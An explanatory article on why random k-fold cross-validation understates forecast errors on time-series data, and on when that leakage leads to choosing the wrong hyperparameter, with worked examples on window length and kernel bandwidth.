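# Random k-fold cross-validation on time-ordered data and the choice of hyperparameters for forecasting

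## What does k-fold cross-validation do, and what changes when the data have a time order?

Cross-validation estimates how well a statistical model will predict data that played no part in fitting it. The analyst fits the model on one part of the data, measures its errors on the rest, then repeats this with different splits and averages the results. Random k-fold cross-validation shuffles the observations, divides them into k groups and tests the model on each group once after fitting it on the others. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, call k-fold arguably the most widely used technique of its kind. It suits data whose order carries no information. The order does matter in a series of daily sales or hourly temperatures, and shuffling such a series means that the model is fitted partly on observations that come later than some of those it is tested on.

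Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces the idea of cross-validation to Larson, who noted in 1931 that people usually apply a regression equation to data other than the data used to fit it. Stone and Geisser made it a general method in the mid-1970s. Early users wanted only to estimate a model's error. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, date the first proposals to use it for choosing between models to 1973 and 1974. Analysts now use it for both purposes, usually in a single run of the same software, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

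### Fitting a model and choosing its hyperparameters

A model has parameters, which a fitting procedure computes from the data, and hyperparameters, which are inputs that someone has to set before the procedure starts (Bischl et al.). In a linear regression, the coefficients are parameters. The strength of a penalty that keeps those coefficients small is a hyperparameter, and so are the maximum depth of a decision tree and the number of past days that a sales forecast uses.

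Training error is a poor guide for choosing hyperparameters. Making a decision tree deeper never increases its training error, and a deep enough tree reproduces every training value, including the noise. Choosing the depth by training error would therefore favor the deepest tree available. A fair comparison needs observations that were not used to fit the models. Each model or setting being compared is called a candidate, so a tree of depth 3 and a tree of depth 8 are two candidates.

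### The procedure

With n observations and a list of candidates, random k-fold runs as follows.

1. Shuffle the observations and deal them into k folds of roughly equal size. Common choices for k are 5 and 10.
2. Set one fold aside. Fit every candidate on the other k − 1 folds.
3. Predict the observations in the fold set aside and record each candidate's average error there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has served once as the test.
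5. Average the k errors of each candidate.
6. Pick the candidate with the lowest average error, refit it on all the data, and forecast.

For a candidate c, the score in step 5 is

CV(c) = (1/k) × Σᵢ (mean error on fold i of c, fitted without fold i).

Evaluating fifty candidates with ten folds takes 500 fits. The refit in step 6 is standard practice. *Futility Analysis in the Cross-Validation of Machine Learning Models* (2014) describes the same last step, training one final model with the chosen settings on the entire training set. Nobody has tested that final model, so using the cross-validation score as an estimate of its future error needs a justification.

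The usual justification for k-fold cross-validation is that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, explains that this means all observations come from the same probability distribution and each is statistically independent of the others. He gives time series as an example of data that violate this assumption. When the assumption holds, a held-out fold is as good as a fresh sample, and Arlot and Celisse justify the whole method by that equivalence.

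Even then, the estimated error is usually slightly too large because each fit uses only a share 1 − 1/k of the data. Picking the lowest of many noisy scores biases that score downward. Both effects also occur in data without a time order, and this section does not focus on them.

### How a series becomes a table

Most machine learning methods expect a table in which each row holds some inputs and a target. A single time series has no such rows, so forecasters build them from its past. A lag is an earlier value of the series. Lag 1 is the value one step back, and lag 2 is the value two steps back. An example is the series 12, 15, 14, 18, 17, 21 with two lags.

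| Row | Lag 2 | Lag 1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 18 |
| 3 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 18 | 17 | 21 |

In general, a series of n values with p lags gives n − p rows. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) uses this construction to turn forecasting into an ordinary regression problem. To forecast the seventh value, the analyst gives the fitted model the inputs 17 and 21.

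The forecast origin is the last time step whose data the forecast may use, here time 6. The horizon is the number of steps from the origin to the value being forecast, here one. A forecast of the ninth value from the same origin would have a horizon of three.

Any cross-validation routine will accept the finished table as an ordinary regression table, even though its rows overlap. The number 18 is the target of row 2 and an input in rows 3 and 4. If row 2 is in the test fold and row 3 is in a training fold, the training data already contain the value to predict.

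This problem does not arise for some forecasting methods because they cannot run on shuffled data. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, notes that many techniques process a series step by step and have difficulty with the gaps left by withheld test points. Random k-fold is therefore mainly an option for models that are fitted to a table of lagged values.

### What a shuffle does to 20 points

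Suppose the table has 20 rows, numbered by the time of their targets, and a shuffle deals them into five folds:

- Fold 1: 2, 8, 9, 17
- Fold 2: 1, 6, 13, 20
- Fold 3: 4, 7, 15, 16
- Fold 4: 3, 11, 12, 18
- Fold 5: 5, 10, 14, 19

Fold 1 is the first test fold. The strip below shows the data relative to test point 8. T marks that point, p a training point before it, f a training point after it, and a dash the other points in the test fold.

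```
time   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19 20
role   p  -  p  p  p  p  p  T  -  f  f  f  f  f  f  f  -  f  f  f
```

Ten of the 16 training points lie after time 8. A real one-step forecast of point 8 would be made at time 7, before any of those ten values existed. Using later values like these in training or validation is called temporal leakage. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, calls it look-ahead bias and says it occurs in all but one of the k iterations. That count fits folds cut from the series in order, where only the last fold has no training data after it. If the data are shuffled first, practically every iteration trains on values later than some of its test points.

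The nearest training points matter most because they tend to resemble the test point. In fold 1, points 2 and 17 have both immediate neighbours in the training set, while points 8 and 9 each have one. Across all five folds, 18 points have two neighbours, and 12 of those have both in the training set.

In a long series, each of a test point's two neighbours in time has a probability of about 1/k of falling into the same fold as the test point, and so about 1 − 1/k of being in the training set. The two neighbours are assigned to folds almost independently, so the probability that both are in the training set is about (1 − 1/k)², and the probability that at least one is there is about 1 − (1/k)².

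| Immediate neighbours in training | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | 81% |
| Exactly one | 32% | 18% |
| None | 4% | 1% |
| At least one | 96% | 99% |

More folds raise these figures. A larger k is attractive for i.i.d. data because each fit uses nearly all the data, but in a time series it also puts more of the test points' neighbours in the training set. In leave-one-out cross-validation, where k equals n, every interior test point has both neighbours in the training set.

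The figures are the same whether the points are a month or a second apart. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in a ship's instrument records, taken once per second, where random k-fold gives most validation points training neighbours on either side. Neighbours a second apart are far more alike than neighbours a month apart.

Cross-validation does not require shuffling the data, as *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) shows. Without shuffling, the folds are contiguous blocks of time, and the method is called blocked k-fold. Most test folds still have training data both before and after them. Rolling-origin validation instead trains each model only on data from before its test period.

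### Serial correlation, stationarity and drift

Time-ordered data can break either half of the i.i.d. assumption, and the two failures are different.

Independence fails when data have serial correlation, which is correlation between values, or between a model's errors, at nearby times. Solar power output is serially correlated because one hour's weather is usually much like the next hour's. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) warns that, after a shuffle, the training data therefore contain hours almost identical to those in the test fold.

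Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes, or the relation between them. It violates the requirement that all observations come from the same distribution. For example, as more households install heat pumps, a cold day raises electricity consumption more than it used to. Drift can be gradual or abrupt, and economists call an abrupt change a structural break.

A time series is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* lists the mean, the variance and the autocorrelation (the correlation of the series with its own past) among the properties that must stay constant. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) uses a stricter definition, under which the joint distribution of the values in a window of any length is the same wherever the window sits in the series. A series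 with a trend or a seasonal cycle does not meet this definition.

A stationary series can still have strong serial correlation. For example, a series in which each value equals 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise is stationary if it has been running for a long time. Neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, at ten steps apart and is below 0.01 at fifty. In a random k-fold split, almost every test point therefore has a strongly correlated neighbour in the training set. If the multiplier were 1 instead of 0.9, the series would be a random walk, which is not stationary because its variance grows with time.

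A table can have a time-like column without having a time order. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) scanned 1,853 datasets from a public repository and found 129 with time-related column names, but could verify only 14 non-financial ones with genuine timestamps. Many of the false positives were durations, such as hours worked per week. The paper judges random cross-validation adequate for typical benchmark data with no temporal structure.

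### Estimating an error and ranking candidates

Step 5 of the procedure produces one number per candidate. People use these numbers to estimate the error that the chosen model will make on real forecasts, and to rank the candidates and choose the best one. Numbers that work well for one of these purposes may not work well for the other.

Cerqueira and colleagues draw an example with four models, A1 to A4, and two estimation methods, E1 and E2. Their drawing carries no figures in its description, but invented ones reproduce its pattern:

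| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True forecast error | 10.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| Estimate by E1 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| Estimate by E2 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 9.5 |

E1's estimates differ from the true errors by 0.6 on average, and E2's by 3.25, so E1 is better for estimating how large the forecast errors will be. But E1 wrongly ranks A2 first, while E2 ranks all four models in the right order.

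Each kind of failure has its own measure. Optimism is how far a validation error falls below the error later made on real forecasts. It is 3.0 for E2's winner and 0.6 for E1's. Statisticians also use the word for the gap between training error and test error. Selection loss, or regret, is the extra forecast error of the chosen candidate over the best one available. It is zero for E2 and 1.0 for E1, where it equals a tenth of the best model's error.

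An estimator as biased as E2 can still rank models well because a ranking depends only on the differences between their scores. In Raschka's simplest case, subtracting ten percentage points from every model's estimated accuracy leaves their order unchanged. Arlot and Celisse state the general requirement that the difference between two candidates' scores should have the same sign as the difference between their true errors, especially for candidates close to the best. They cite a 1992 study by Breiman and Spector in which leave-one-out gave the best error estimates but 10-fold cross-validation was better for choosing the model.

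Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, shows that estimating a model's error and choosing between models can be very different tasks for cross-validation, even with i.i.d. data. He simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,600 observations each and compared regression forests with boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. The forests were noticeably more accurate, but the two methods' cross-validation errors had nearly indistinguishable distributions across the simulations. The forests came out consistently ahead only when Wager subtracted one method's error from the other's within each dataset.

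A validation error includes the average squared noise in the sample, which no method can predict and which varies from sample to sample by an amount of order 1/√n. In the setting Wager analyses, this variation is larger than the difference in accuracy between the two methods being compared. But both methods' validation errors include the same noise, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other.

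*Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes much of the time-series literature as testing whether cross-validation recovers the true error, with a smaller body of work on how it affects the choice of model. Evidence that random k-fold understates forecast errors does not by itself show that it picks the wrong hyperparameter. If temporal leakage lowered every candidate's error by the same amount, the reduction would cancel when the candidates were compared, just as Wager's noise does. But leakage may lower the error of a flexible candidate more than that of a rigid one, because the flexible candidate can exploit the neighbours of each test point, and in that case the reduction would not cancel.

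## How does training on the future make the past easier to predict?

Temporal leakage lowers validation errors in three ways. A test point's random error can be correlated with the errors of training points close to it in time. Training and test rows can contain the same observations. The training data can also show how the series behaved during the test period. A split that prevents one of these forms of leakage may still allow another.

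### Correlated errors

Suppose each observation is the sum of an underlying curve and a random error, yᵢ = mᵢ + eᵢ, where the errors average zero and have variance σ². A model fitted without point i predicts the value pᵢ there. Its validation error is

yᵢ − pᵢ = (mᵢ − pᵢ) + eᵢ,

and squaring both sides gives

(yᵢ − pᵢ)² = (mᵢ − pᵢ)² + eᵢ² + 2eᵢmᵢ − 2eᵢpᵢ.

Now average over many imaginary repetitions of the data. The term eᵢ² averages σ². The curve value mᵢ is a fixed number, so 2eᵢmᵢ averages zero. Because eᵢ has mean zero, the average of eᵢpᵢ is the covariance of the error and the prediction. Therefore

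expected validation error = σ² + E(mᵢ − pᵢ)² − 2 Cov(eᵢ, pᵢ).

The first term is the noise variance and the second is the squared error of the fitted curve. *Kernel Regression in the Presence of Correlated Errors* (De Brabanter et al., 2011) proves this identity for leave-one-out cross-validation, and the same algebra holds for a test point in any fold.

The prediction pᵢ depends only on the training data, which contain no information about eᵢ if the errors are independent, so the covariance between pᵢ and eᵢ is then zero. Many models predict with a weighted average of the training values, pᵢ = Σ wⱼyⱼ, which makes the covariance Σ wⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ). If the errors are serially correlated, points close to i usually have the largest weights and the errors most like eᵢ, so the sum is positive. For example, if a heatwave missing from the model's inputs raised electricity demand on Tuesday, it probably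 raised demand on Monday and Wednesday too, and a model fitted to those two days predicts part of Tuesday's error.

Take a series that fluctuates around a constant level, with error variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9ᵈ between errors d steps apart. The model copies the nearest training value.

| Case | Noise variance | Squared error of fitted curve | 2 × covariance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
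| Independent errors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Validation, training point one step away | 1 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Real forecast, horizon 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Real forecast, horizon 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

Correlation cuts the expected error from 2 to 0.2, although the copied value is no closer to the underlying level than before. That figure is accurate at horizon 1, since a real forecast can also copy the previous value. At horizon 10, the most recent value a forecaster can copy is ten steps old, and the real error is 1.30. Random k-fold still gives about 0.2, because nearly every test point has an immediate neighbour in the training set.

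Later data can also make the score too low at horizon 1. A model that averages the values just before and just after the test point has an expected error of 0.105, while no linear forecast from past values of this series can get below 0.19.

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, give the general rule for squared error. When the noise variance and the squared error of the fitted curve are the same in validation as in real use,

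real error − expected validation error = 2 × (covariance in validation − covariance in real use).

In the example at horizon 10, this is 2 × (0.9 − 0.35) = 1.10, the difference between 1.30 and 0.20. Cross-validation is therefore biased when a held-out point is more strongly correlated with its training data than a real target will be, and correlation alone is not enough to bias it. Rabinowicz and Rosset illustrate this with a climate map drawn from scattered measurements. Ordinary cross-validation gives the right error if the map is meant to fill in places between the measured ones in the same year, but the error is too low if the map is meant to describe next year, because measurements from one year have more in common with each other than with next year's. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends the analysis beyond squared error to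 general loss functions.

This bias can arise even when a model isn't designed to exploit correlation. Rabinowicz and Rosset show this for generalized least squares, a regression method that estimates only the average relation between inputs and outcome. Shared errors in the training data still shift its coefficients.

The size of the covariance depends on the model. For a kernel smoother, which averages the values inside a moving window, De Brabanter and colleagues find that the covariance grows with the sum of the error autocovariances and shrinks as the window includes more points. Narrow windows therefore get the largest reduction in cross-validation error. Consistent with this, Hart (1991) found in *Kernel Regression Estimation with Time Series Errors* that cross-validation produces extremely rough curves when errors are strongly correlated.

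### Overlapping rows

Unlike serial correlation, which is a property of the data, overlap comes from how the analyst builds the table. A held-out target can still appear in the training set as an input, as the value 18 does in the six-value series.

The model cannot look the answer up, since nothing in the table links that input to the held-out target, but it can gain from the similarity between rows. With 30 lags, two rows one step apart share 29 input values, each shifted by one column. In a smooth series, the shift hardly matters and the rows look almost the same. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the target of the most similar training row, may then predict the test row's target using the value that came one step after it. In a series that changes sharply from step to step, the shifted rows look quite different, and the overlap helps much less. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2023),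 in *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting*, cite a proof that k-fold remains valid, despite the overlap, for autoregressions (models that predict a series from its own lags) with i.i.d. errors.

Sensor recordings are a more extreme case. To recognise walking or sitting from a wearable sensor, researchers cut the recording into short windows and classify each one. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) notes that windows with 75% overlap give about four times as many test rows as windows without overlap, but not four times as many independent tests. Each window then shares raw measurements with the three windows on either side. Under random 10-fold cross-validation, the chance that all six fall into the same fold as the window itself, leaving none in the training data, is about one in a million.

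Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023), in *Too Good To Be True*, report that this combination of sliding windows and random k-fold overestimates accuracy. *Description of Structural Biases and Associated Data in Sensor-Rich Environments* (2021) calls the problem neighbourhood bias and describes a remedy that groups adjacent windows into longer segments and assigns whole segments to folds.

Targets can overlap as well. Suppose daily sales vary randomly around a known average, independently from day to day and with variance 1, and the target is the total for the next seven days. Earlier sales don't help predict these totals, so the best forecast is their average, with an expected squared error of 7. But two targets that start one day apart share six of their seven days. If the training set includes the totals that start one day earlier and one day later, a model that knows the date can average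 them. The five days that all three totals share then cancel out of the error, and the expected squared error falls to 1.

The identity gives the same answer. The noise variance is 7, the squared error of the fitted curve is 6 and the covariance is 6, so the expected validation error is 7 + 6 − 2 × 6 = 1. The daily errors were independent, so the errors of neighbouring rows were correlated only because the rows overlap. A real forecaster cannot benefit from this overlap, because the last complete week shares no day with the coming one.

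A chronological split can keep the same targets from appearing in both training and testing. *Hopformer* (2026), which presents a forecasting model, uses non-overlapping date ranges for the targets in fitting, validation and testing. Forecast horizons still overlap within the validation range and within the test range.

### Drift

Drift lowers validation errors even when the random errors are independent and no rows overlap. It does so mainly by reducing the second term of the identity, the squared error of the fitted curve.

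Suppose sales average 100 a day up to day 60 and 140 a day from day 61 to day 100. Random 5-fold cross-validation leaves about 32 of the last 40 days in each training set. A flexible model with the date as an input learns the new level from those days and predicts the held-out ones well. A forecaster at day 60 has seen only the old level, so it predicts 100 and is too low by 40 on average. A gradual trend has a similar effect. If sales rise by one unit a day, copying the nearest training value is usually wrong by about one unit in validation, but by ten units when forecasting ten days ahead.

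Training on later data can help a model even when the date is not one of its inputs. If cold weather affects electricity use more as heat pumps spread, a model fitted to shuffled days from every year has learned partly from the stronger effect in the final year. In each of these cases, random k-fold measures how well the model fills gaps in a known history, while a forecast has to extend that history. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* also describes the score from a random split as a measure of interpolation.

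Correcting for the covariance does not solve this problem. Rabinowicz and Rosset's results assume that training and prediction points come from the same overall distribution, and they say forecasts beyond the observed time range violate this assumption and need further research.

### Later data and nearby data

Random k-fold trains on both the future and the test point's immediate neighbours, which have separate effects. In a stationary series, an error one step after the test point is as strongly correlated with the test error as an error one step before it, so the covariance term is the same in both directions. The advantage from correlated errors and overlapping rows therefore depends on how near the training points are to the test point. Drift gives a different advantage, which comes from having training data from during or after the change.

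Blocked k-fold removes most of the nearby data from the training set but keeps the later data. With 1,000 rows in ten blocks of 100, a row in the middle of an interior block is about 50 steps from the nearest training row, too far for errors in the example series to be noticeably correlated. Only about a fifth of the rows in such a block have a training row within ten steps. But the training set for every block except the last includes later data, so a model can still learn about a change in level that happened before or during the test block. *Efficient implementations of echo state network cross-validation* (2020) makes a similar point about echo state networks, a type of recurrent neural network. With contiguous folds, the only information that crosses the boundary between folds is the trace that past inputs leave in the network's internal state.

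Another way to separate the two is to leave a gap around the test point. Babii and colleagues describe a version of leave-one-out that drops l observations on each side of it. With 100 observations and l = 3, the model tested on point 50 is trained on points 1 to 46 and 54 to 100. Slightly more than half the training data still come from the future, but no training point is an immediate neighbour of the test point.

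| Split | Later data in training | Immediate neighbours in training |
|---|---|---|
| Random k-fold | Yes | Almost always, usually on both sides |
| Leave-one-out with a gap | Yes, except near the end of the series | No |
| Blocked k-fold | Yes, except for the last fold | Only at the edges of folds |
| Rolling-origin validation | No | Only earlier ones, at the start of a test period |

Leaving a gap around each test point removes only part of the correlation. De Brabanter and colleagues show that for a kernel smoother, dropping l neighbours on each side removes just the first l autocovariances from the sum. In the example series, the autocovariances sum to 9, and a gap of ten steps leaves 3.1.

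A gap can also make the error estimate too high. Rabinowicz and Rosset object to this kind of separation when correlated training data is available in the real task. In the example, copying a value eleven steps away gives an expected error of 1.37, while a real one-step forecast that copies yesterday's value has an error of 0.20.

### Windows built before the split

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested the effect of building overlapping windows before splitting the data. They trained an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, on 1,462 daily temperature records from 2013 to 2017. In the leaky version they built windows from the whole series and then divided them into folds, while in the clean version they divided the series first and built windows within each part. They repeated each experiment ten times and compared the root mean squared error (RMSE)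 under 10-fold cross-validation.

| Input window (days) | Lag step | Clean RMSE | Leaky RMSE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.9359 | 1.8646 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 2 | 2.0868 | 1.6841 | 19.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.8925 | 2.2987 | 20.5% |
| 7 | 1 | 1.7607 | 1.6347 | 7.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.7308 | 1.6476 | 4.8% |

The paper treats a larger lag step as a longer forecast horizon. The input window, not the lag step, sets how many past values the network receives.

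These folds were contiguous and unshuffled, so the table describes blocked k-fold and is little guide to the size of the effect under random k-fold. Even for blocked folds, the 19.3% is an uncertain measure of leakage. A fold holds about 146 days, and only windows within about a dozen days of a cut can include data from both sides, which is a small overlap to account for a fifth of the error. The clean version also omits windows that span a cut, so the two versions differ in the rows they use as well as in leakage.

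These results are unstable. At lag step 2, the clean runs had a standard deviation of 0.4728, compared with 0.012 for the leaky runs. The leaky error was also lower at step 2 than at step 1, even though a longer horizon should be harder to predict. With a single sequential 80/20 split, the difference between clean and leaky results ranged from −2.5% to +2.6%.

The same paper also compares random and sequential splits, which comes closer to isolating the effect of shuffling. With 50 rounds of training and windows built before the split, 10-fold cross-validation gave an RMSE of 1.67 with random splits and 1.85 with sequential ones, a difference of about 10%. Both versions train on later data, so most of the difference probably comes from training data close in time to the test data. However, the methods section describes only unshuffled folds, so it is unclear how the random splits were made.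 Neither figure is the error of a real forecast, so the comparison does not directly measure how optimistic either estimate is.

### A control for training-set size

Random k-fold and rolling-origin validation differ in how much data they train on, so a gap between their scores may not come from temporal leakage alone. With 12,000 rows, random 5-fold trains on 9,600 each time. Rolling-origin validation with the same rows cut into six equal blocks trains on 2,000, then 4,000, and so on up to 10,000, an average of 6,000. Models fitted to fewer rows usually predict worse, so random k-fold would tend to score better even if the order of the rows didn't matter.

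*Which Leakage Types Matter?* controls for training-set size by shuffling the rows and then training on sets that grow as they do in the rolling-origin test. Only the shuffled version trains on the future, so the paper measures the temporal effect as the difference between the two versions' scores. The score is AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

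| Datasets | Number | Mean AUC gain from shuffling | Share with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine timestamps, not financial | 14 | +0.023 | 57% |
| Currency pairs | 92 | −0.006 | 42% |
| Time-like columns without a time order | 23 | +0.002 | Not given |

The currency datasets serve as a check. In an efficient market, past prices contain no pattern that a model can exploit, so shuffling should bring no gain. The average result on these datasets matched that expectation.

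The gains vary across the 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, and the 57% share is eight of those datasets. The paper reports gains of about 0.03 for an electricity market and a drug directory, and 0.02 for road safety. For credit card fraud, the gain was 0.12 on a subsample of 20,000 rows but only 0.013 on all 284,000 rows after controlling for training size. If the mean includes the subsample figure, that dataset accounts for more than a third of the total gain.

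The control does not separate the three routes, because its shuffled version includes both nearby rows and data from later regimes. The datasets are also classification problems, so their AUC gains do not convert into forecast errors. According to the paper, +0.023 is not an upper bound, because features built with look-ahead could inflate scores much more in working forecasting systems.

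## When does the advantage make the wrong hyperparameter win?

Optimism that every candidate shares cancels in a comparison, so only unequal optimism can make the wrong candidate win. Write F(c) for the error that candidate c makes on real forecasts and O(c) for its optimism. Its expected validation error is then V(c) = F(c) − O(c), and candidate a beats candidate b in validation when

O(a) − O(b) > F(a) − F(b).

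A worse candidate can therefore win only if its extra optimism exceeds its extra forecast error.

Suppose two candidates have forecast errors of 10 and 11. If leakage takes 4 off the first and 5.5 off the second, their cross-validation errors are 6 and 5.5. The second candidate is selected even though it forecasts worse, and the selection loss is 11 − 10 = 1.

When a worse candidate wins, the inequality also limits the selection loss, F(a) − F(b), to less than the difference in optimism. Unequal optimism is sometimes harmless. If leakage cuts every candidate's error by 30%, larger errors fall by more, but the candidates' ranking stays the same.

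Two small examples show how optimism can differ between candidates. Both use leave-one-out cross-validation and a model that predicts each value by averaging the m training values nearest to it in time, where m is the hyperparameter. In validation, half of those values come from before the test point and half from after it, whereas in a real forecast all m come from before. The errors reported are expected squared errors, so they contain no sampling noise.

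### A window chosen too long

Suppose a shop's daily sales are the sum of an underlying level and random noise with variance 4. The level follows a random walk whose daily steps have variance 1. Averaging more days removes more noise, but it also includes days when the level was different.

Let m = 2j, so that validation averages j days on each side of the test day. The validation error has three parts:

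- The noise in the held-out value contributes 4.
- The noise left in the average contributes 4/m.
- The movement of the level contributes the rest. Add up the differences between the test day's level and the levels of the j days on one side. The step nearest the test day enters this sum j times, the next step j − 1 times, and so on, so the sum has variance j² + (j − 1)² + … + 1 = j(j + 1)(2j + 1)/6. The two sides are independent, which doubles the variance, and averaging divides it by m² = 4j².

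The total is

V(m) = 4 + 4/m + (j + 1)(2j + 1)/(12j).

A forecast for the next day has all m days on one side, so the same argument gives

F(m) = 4 + 4/m + (m + 1)(2m + 1)/(6m).

| m | Validation error | One-step forecast error | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.50 | 7.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5.63 | **6.88** | 1.25 |
| 6 | 5.44 | 7.19 | 1.75 |
| 8 | **5.44** | 7.69 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 8.25 | 2.75 |

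Validation error is lowest at m = 8, though m = 6 has the same error after rounding. The best window for forecasting is m = 4. Choosing m = 8 instead raises the forecast error from 6.875 to 7.69, a selection loss of 12%. The validation estimate for m = 8 is 5.44, which is 29% below its actual forecast error.

The difference between the two formulas, the optimism, is exactly (m + 1)/4, so each extra day in the window adds 1/4 to it. If sales have been rising, sales are too low on the days before the test day and too high on the days after it, and these errors partly cancel when validation averages them. A forecaster has only the earlier days, and a longer average lags further behind the current level.

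If m could take any value, V would be lowest at √(12s + 2) and F at √(3s + ½), where s is the noise variance divided by the step variance. The first value is always twice the second, but the effect of doubling the window on forecast error depends on the noise. With a noise variance of 100, validation selects m = 34 instead of 18, the best even window for forecasting. This raises the forecast error by only 2.4%, because most of the error is unpredictable noise.

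Using fewer folds also reduces the increase in forecast error in this example. Under random 5-fold or 10-fold, some neighbours of each test point are missing from the training data, so the average includes more distant values. If it still includes equally many values from each side, the movement term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/k). This puts m = 6 narrowly ahead of m = 8, with scores of 5.64 and 5.67 for five folds and 5.53 and 5.54 for ten. Choosing m = 6 increases forecast error by 4.6% instead of 12%. The scores would also vary from sample to sample, and they are close enough that a single run could easily favor a neighbouring window.

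A longer horizon makes the estimate worse but doesn't change the ranking. Between the next day and day h, the level takes h − 1 further steps, which add h − 1 to every candidate's forecast error. At a horizon of ten days, m = 4 has an error of 15.88 and m = 8 has 16.69. The estimate of 5.44 is 67% too low, but the selection loss is still 0.81, or 5% of the larger error.

### A window chosen too short

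Optimism favors short windows when the level is fixed and the errors are serially correlated. An example is a series with a known mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8ᵈ between values d steps apart. One candidate averages the two nearest training values (m = 2). The other uses a window so long that it always predicts the mean, 0.

The mean has an expected squared error of 1, in validation and at every forecast horizon. For the two-value average, the error is the variance of the target, plus the variance of the average, minus twice the covariance between them. In validation, the two values lie on either side of the target and have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, so

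V = 1 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.22.

Ten steps ahead, the two values are the last two observed, and their correlation with the target has almost gone:

F = 1 + 0.90 − 2 × 0.097 = 1.71.

Validation therefore strongly favours the short window, with an error of 0.22 against 1 for the mean, although the short window's forecasts are 71% worse. The optimism is 1.49 for the short window and zero for the mean. By the covariance identity, the mean has no optimism because it gives no weight to the test point's neighbours and so does not benefit from the errors they share with that point.

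The short window is the right choice at short horizons:

| Horizon | Two-value average | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 1 |

Leave-one-out ranks the two candidates correctly up to three steps ahead, even though its estimate is less than half the true error even at horizon 1. From four steps on, it ranks them wrongly. The model's only input is the date, so its validation score is the same at every horizon and doesn't show where the correct ranking changes. Using fewer folds hardly helps here. With five folds, the short window's validation error rises only from 0.22 to 0.27.

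In the two examples, which use the same model, random k-fold favors windows that are too long when the level wanders and too short when errors are correlated around a fixed level. Real series can have both features, so an analyst cannot assume that random k-fold always selects the more flexible candidate.

### Window width in curve fitting

Statisticians have studied the second kind of mistake since the 1980s as a problem of bandwidth choice. They assume that the data are a smooth curve plus errors and estimate the curve with a kernel smoother, whose bandwidth sets how wide a stretch of data it averages. In *On Bandwidth Choice in Nonparametric Regression with Both Short- and Long-Range Dependent Errors*, Hall, Lahiri and Polzehl (1995) single out Altman (1990), Chu and Marron (1991) and Hart (1991) as early papers on why cross-validation fails at choosing the bandwidth and how to correct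 it.

These studies measure curve error, the squared distance between the fitted curve and the true one. Curve error matters at forecast horizons long enough for the error correlation to fade, because the forecast error there is the noise variance plus the squared error of the extrapolated curve. At shorter horizons, a curve that is much too rough can still forecast well, as the two-value average does up to three steps ahead. The studies also measure curve error inside the observed period, where the curve is easier to fit than beyond the period's end.

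Hart proved in 1991 what Hart and Wehrly had found empirically in 1986. With n observations and a bandwidth of h, measured as a fraction of the series, the expected leave-one-out score in a large sample is roughly

σ² + c/(nh).

If the errors are sufficiently positively correlated, c is negative, so the score keeps falling as h shrinks, and the selected curve runs almost through every data point. The correlation does not have to be strong. With a common choice of kernel, a correlation of 0.164 between neighbouring errors is enough to make c negative if the correlation fades geometrically, as in the example above. If more distant errors are uncorrelated, a correlation of 0.25 between neighbours is enough.

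Hart explains the result in terms of the best prediction of a held-out point. With independent errors, the best prediction is the curve itself, so the candidate that predicts best is also the one closest to the curve. With geometrically fading correlation, the best prediction adds ρ/(1 + ρ²) times each neighbour's error to the curve, where ρ is the correlation between neighbours. For ρ = 0.8, that weight is 0.488, close to the one half used by the two-value average. The average's validation error of 0.22 is therefore very close to 0.2195, the minimum for any linear prediction from the other points. Leave-one-out selects a method that fills in missing values very well but here estimates the curve poorly.

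The best bandwidth moves the other way. De Brabanter and colleagues show that, for correlation that fades fast enough, the ideal bandwidth in a large sample is the ideal one for independent errors multiplied by

[1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)]^(1/5),

where ρₖ is the correlation between errors k steps apart. If ρₖ = 0.8ᵏ, the sum is 4 and the factor is 9^(1/5), or 1.55. The smoother should average over a window about half as wide again, because correlated observations carry less information and it takes more of them to average out the noise.

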